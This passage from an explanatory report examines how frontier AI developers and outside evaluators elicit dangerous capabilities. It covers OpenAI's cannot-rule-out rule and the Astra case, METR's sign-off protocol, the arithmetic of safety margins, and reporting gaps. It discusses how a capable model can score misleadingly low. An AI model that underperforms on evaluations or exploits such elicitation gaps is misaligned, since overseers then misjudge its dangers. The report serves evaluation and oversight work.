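OpenAI says in its framework that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. But if elicitation yields only a lower bound on capability, a low score can't rule this out by itself. OpenAI also considers outside evaluations, expert testing and the quality of the methods before making an overall judgement. The framework's section on risk assessment doesn't specify how many tokens, how many attempts or how much fine-tuning would justify treating a low score as grounds for ruling out a capability.

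OpenAI's handling of Astra shows the precautionary rule in practice. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level in its own rules. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold. In the 25 days between, it kept many Astra-related and cyber research jobs on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. If OpenAI had waited for proof, that work could have continued under weaker protection.

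One correct precaution doesn't show how often the rule raises false alarms. The rule was also applied here because internal tests had shown significant advances in Astra's abilities. A capable model that scores low because of a poor setup is more worrying, since people may have no reason to doubt that it is below the threshold.

The "Critical" level comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a separate, older document. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, quotes the same lower-bound principle and notes that OpenAI planned to combine frequent tests that take few resources with rarer, more rigorous ones. The commentary adds that the framework doesn't describe capability evaluations in detail. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again, so these provisions may change.

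### An outside grading

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 weighted criteria to compare the published frameworks of 12 companies with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without new science. This combined score would have been lowest, at 39%, in risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk a company will accept and how it measures whether it has reached that level. The median there was 17%, and every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate.

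These grades cover whole frameworks, so they don't measure how well a company elicits its models' capabilities. Stelling and colleagues checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and they consider low scores natural in such a young field. They also warn that practice may differ from the documents, so a company's framework may be a poor guide to how carefully it tests.

They also found that most companies qualified important commitments with phrases such as "as appropriate", which makes it hard to tell whether the companies kept those commitments. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine might discourage developers from making specific promises, such as ten attempts at 100 million tokens, because these would be easy to check, while almost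 any effort could satisfy a promise of appropriate elicitation.

The grades date from December 2025, before OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework states the lower-bound and cannot-rule-out rules plainly, but phrases such as "appropriate safety margins" still leave the company wide discretion. A newer version also isn't necessarily stricter, since Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions weakened commitments without a clear justification.

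### METR's sign-off

METR's 2024 guidelines, the source of its scheme for sorting failures, end with a way to make evaluators answerable for a score. They write a report that explains every test run in which the agent fell short of the best possible result. They also list warning signs, such as wildly different scores on the same task or frequent failures on easy ones. Then they make two declarations:

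- They know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and don't think another team is likely to improve significantly on their score.
- They believe that their safety margin is large enough, so that the projected abilities will not fall far short of the real ones.

In the first declaration, the evaluators vouch only that no known approach would predictably produce a large gain within a week. METR accepts that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might do so.

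Ideally, a second team then tries to beat the score, and someone later compares the projected abilities with what agents achieve. The second team is the most valuable part of the proposal because it tests the declaration instead of relying on the evaluators' confidence. Carlini's challenge to the CORE-Bench score of Opus 4.5 was an unplanned example of such a test. Evaluators using METR's guidelines might have questioned that score earlier, since under those guidelines a new model should not do noticeably worse than older ones at basic agent skills.

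If a developer's team has worked on elicitation for a month without large gains, METR considers this moderately good evidence that nobody else could achieve them without a large effort. The team may still have missed a simple trick, and general progress in agents may later make the same gains easy.

METR also recommends running the whole procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4, to check that the score is reasonable. This can expose a fault that affects every model, but it would not reveal that a token budget large enough for GPT-4 is too small for a newer model that can use more tokens. METR intended to publish the expected reference score after a full trial.

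The protocol requires a larger compute budget than current practice, at least twice the cost of the human labour for each task. For The Last Ones, at the hourly rate assumed earlier, that means $4,000 per attempt, 50 times the limit that McFadyen and colleagues list. Ten attempts would cost up to $40,000, or 2% of METR's ceiling for a full evaluation.

METR lets evaluators stop the harder tasks early if the model is obviously unlikely to succeed. This is risky on long simulations. For example, even a capable agent would not have finished The Last Ones after 10 million tokens.

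### Setting a safety margin

A safety margin is the allowance a developer adds to a measured score before comparing it with a danger threshold. METR's protocol offers a convenient scale for an example. It sorts tasks into seven levels by the time a human needs, with each level covering tasks four times as long as the level before. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds the seven averages to get L. The model's horizon in hours is then

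H = 4^L / 60.

A model that passes every task up to an hour long and fails every longer one has L = 3 and a horizon of 64 minutes.

The margin can be based on past experiments. In METR's (2024) GPT-4 experiment, better scaffolds added 8 percentage points and OpenAI's training added 26. The table starts from one of METR's example profiles and adds each gain to every level up to 16 hours, capped at 100%.

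| Time a human needs | Measured success | With 8 points added | With 26 points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 80% | 88% | 100% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 50% | 58% | 76% |
| 4 to 16 hours | 10% | 18% | 36% |
| Over 16 hours (two levels) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| L | 3.34 | 3.64 | 4.12 |
| Horizon | 1.7 hours | 2.6 hours | 5.0 hours |

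If the developer had set the threshold at four hours, the model would pass with the small margin and fail with the large one, on the same measured score. The treatment of the longest tasks matters just as much. With that score unchanged, the horizon would be 10.4 hours if the 26 points also applied to the two levels above 16 hours.

The argument for the small margin is that a developer that has already trained its model well to act as an agent might expect further work to improve the model as little as METR's did. Larger margins would impose costly safeguards on models that may never reach the threshold. METR also thought its estimates might be too high, because it had selected tasks on which agents of that strength were likely to differ.

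The argument for a larger margin is at least as strong. METR had only limited access for fine-tuning and left many obvious techniques untried. Dangerous tasks may also be further from what OpenAI had trained the model to do, which would leave more room for easy gains. In later work, a different scaffold raised Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench by 36 points, and a larger token budget made the time horizon of leading models on AISI's CTFs seven times longer. AISI defines the horizon differently, but a sevenfold increase would raise the horizon in the example from 1.7 to about 12 hours.

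The size of the margin also depends on how long it has to last. For a hosted model, it must cover the improvements people could make before the next evaluation, while for published weights it must cover all later progress too. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a draft of March 2024, expresses such gains as the multiple of training compute that would bring the same improvement. A developer could then combine the gains from better elicitation and larger models in one unit, but the draft carries a warning that it contains a lot of guess-work.

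A safety margin that multiplies the score has no effect when no run finishes, because any multiple of zero is zero. The developer can instead apply the margin to a partial score, such as the number of completed steps, or build it into the test by giving the agent more tokens and help than an attacker would have. OpenAI's policy is to treat a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule that out. This avoids choosing a numerical margin, but someone still has to decide how much doubt is enough to trigger the policy.

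### What developers and evaluators report

Readers need to know what effort went into a score before they can judge any margin. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the safety documents of eight developers with the Code's elicitation duty and found relevant techniques in three of them, as the table shows. "Weapons tests" here means tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge.

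| Technique | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and attempts | Flexible token limits in cyber tests; five attempts in a virology test | 12 attempts in CTFs and simulated networks | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests |
| Scaffold | Resets and automatic summaries in a cyber benchmark | Used where relevant; tests not specified | Reflection loops and other agent software in cyber, machine-learning and deception tests |
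| Prompts | Revised after a study of failures in weapons tests | Used where relevant; tests not specified | Adapted in weapons and cyber tests |
| Version trained not to refuse | Used in weapons tests | Used where relevant; tests not specified | None listed |

The Institute entered "Not Mentioned" for the other five: Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Those developers may have made some effort, but a reader had no basis for crediting them with any.

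Even the three that reported techniques varied in how much detail they gave. The number of attempts is useful by itself, because twelve failures in twelve attempts on one simulated network would put a 95% upper bound of 22% on the success rate in that setup. But if a developer says it used better scaffolds "where relevant" without naming the tests, a reader cannot tell whether a particular failure occurred with a good scaffold or a basic one.

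Google DeepMind's machine-learning tests illustrate another gap. The reported budgets were 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours, each about 32 hours in total. No run lasted longer than two hours, but a reader who saw only the total might take it for evidence about much longer work.

The models in that comparison are a year old. Several long exercises from 2026, described in earlier sections, show what a reader can work out from fuller accounts. The four results below all come from outside evaluators or researchers, and the last two concern open-ended research rather than an attack.

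| Result in 2026 | Limit per attempt | Attempts | Scaffold | Evidence on whether more effort would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 did not finish The Last Ones (AISI) | 100 million tokens | 10 | One setup | AISI expected scores on its simulations to rise with larger budgets |
| Eight public models did not reach the top of ExploitBench's ladder in the main setup (Lee and Brumley) | 300 turns | 3 per bug | A common scaffold; OpenAI's own also tried with GPT-5.5 | Stuck agents often had turns left, but GPT-5.5 succeeded once in the other scaffold |
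| Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two weak research papers (Kirgis and colleagues) | Six days and $3,000 | 1 per question | Revised after pilot runs | Both agents left more than half of the money unspent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one weak research paper (Kirgis and colleagues) | Six days and $3,000 | 1 | Codex, with restarts after early stops | The agent spent all the money in just over two days |

These accounts state the limits, so a reader can see which follow-up each result calls for, such as rerunning Opus 4.6 and Sol with a larger budget, and the public models on ExploitBench with another scaffold.

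The number of attempts also determines which conclusions the data support. Three failures on a single ExploitBench bug are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. But each model failed all 123 attempts across the 41 bugs, which limits its average success rate in the main setup to about 2.4%, if the attempts were independent. The benchmark therefore provides good evidence about the models' average performance in that setup, but little evidence about whether a persistent attacker could exploit a particular bug.

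Readers need the evidence behind a verdict as well as the verdict itself, because two evaluators can agree that a model is below a threshold even when their evidence differs greatly in strength. The summary of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three GPT-5.6 models below the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR reached a similar verdict on Sol but could not settle the question with its own measurement.

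### How much to disclose, and to whom

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. The transcript of an attack simulation may contain methods that would help a real attacker. It may also contain the test's solution, and later models trained on it could pass the test from memory. METR recommends keeping such solutions out of training data, which is harder once they are on the public web.

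Thorough testing also takes time and staff. The Code's 20 business days, like METR's month, can delay a release if the developer tests only the finished model, and better documentation adds to the work. Precautions after an inconclusive result also cost money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. These burdens are heavier for small companies, which is why the Code lets them send less detailed reports.

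METR points out that a developer can get a low score without knowing the test tasks or training the model to fail them. A model built as a chat assistant will usually do badly on long autonomous tasks unless someone works to elicit its abilities, so keeping the tasks secret doesn't prevent misleadingly low scores. Someone has to check the elicitation, and METR suggests that outside evaluators could do all of it themselves or review the developer's report. A weaker option is a public statement by the developer that it tried its best, which whistleblowers could expose if it were false.

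The security objection applies much more to some details than to others. A short table could give the token limit, the number of attempts, why runs ended and whether scores were still rising. An attacker might learn from it which budget is too small, but not how to carry out the operation. The evaluators should already have these figures, so publishing them would take little work. Transcripts, attack tools and fine-tuned weights are more sensitive, but a regulator or vetted evaluator can examine them in private.

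The EU Code follows this division in part by having developers send detailed reports to the AI Office under the Act's confidentiality rules. Private reporting protects the public only if the regulator has enough experts to read what it receives. The experts who led the drafting supported a proposal to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people and wanted a dedicated channel for whistleblowers.

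The Code also gives outsiders a way to test a developer's claim after release. Unless a model counts as similarly safe, its developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The developer normally may not delay their findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator who doubts a negative result could repeat the test with a better scaffold or a larger budget and publish the outcome.
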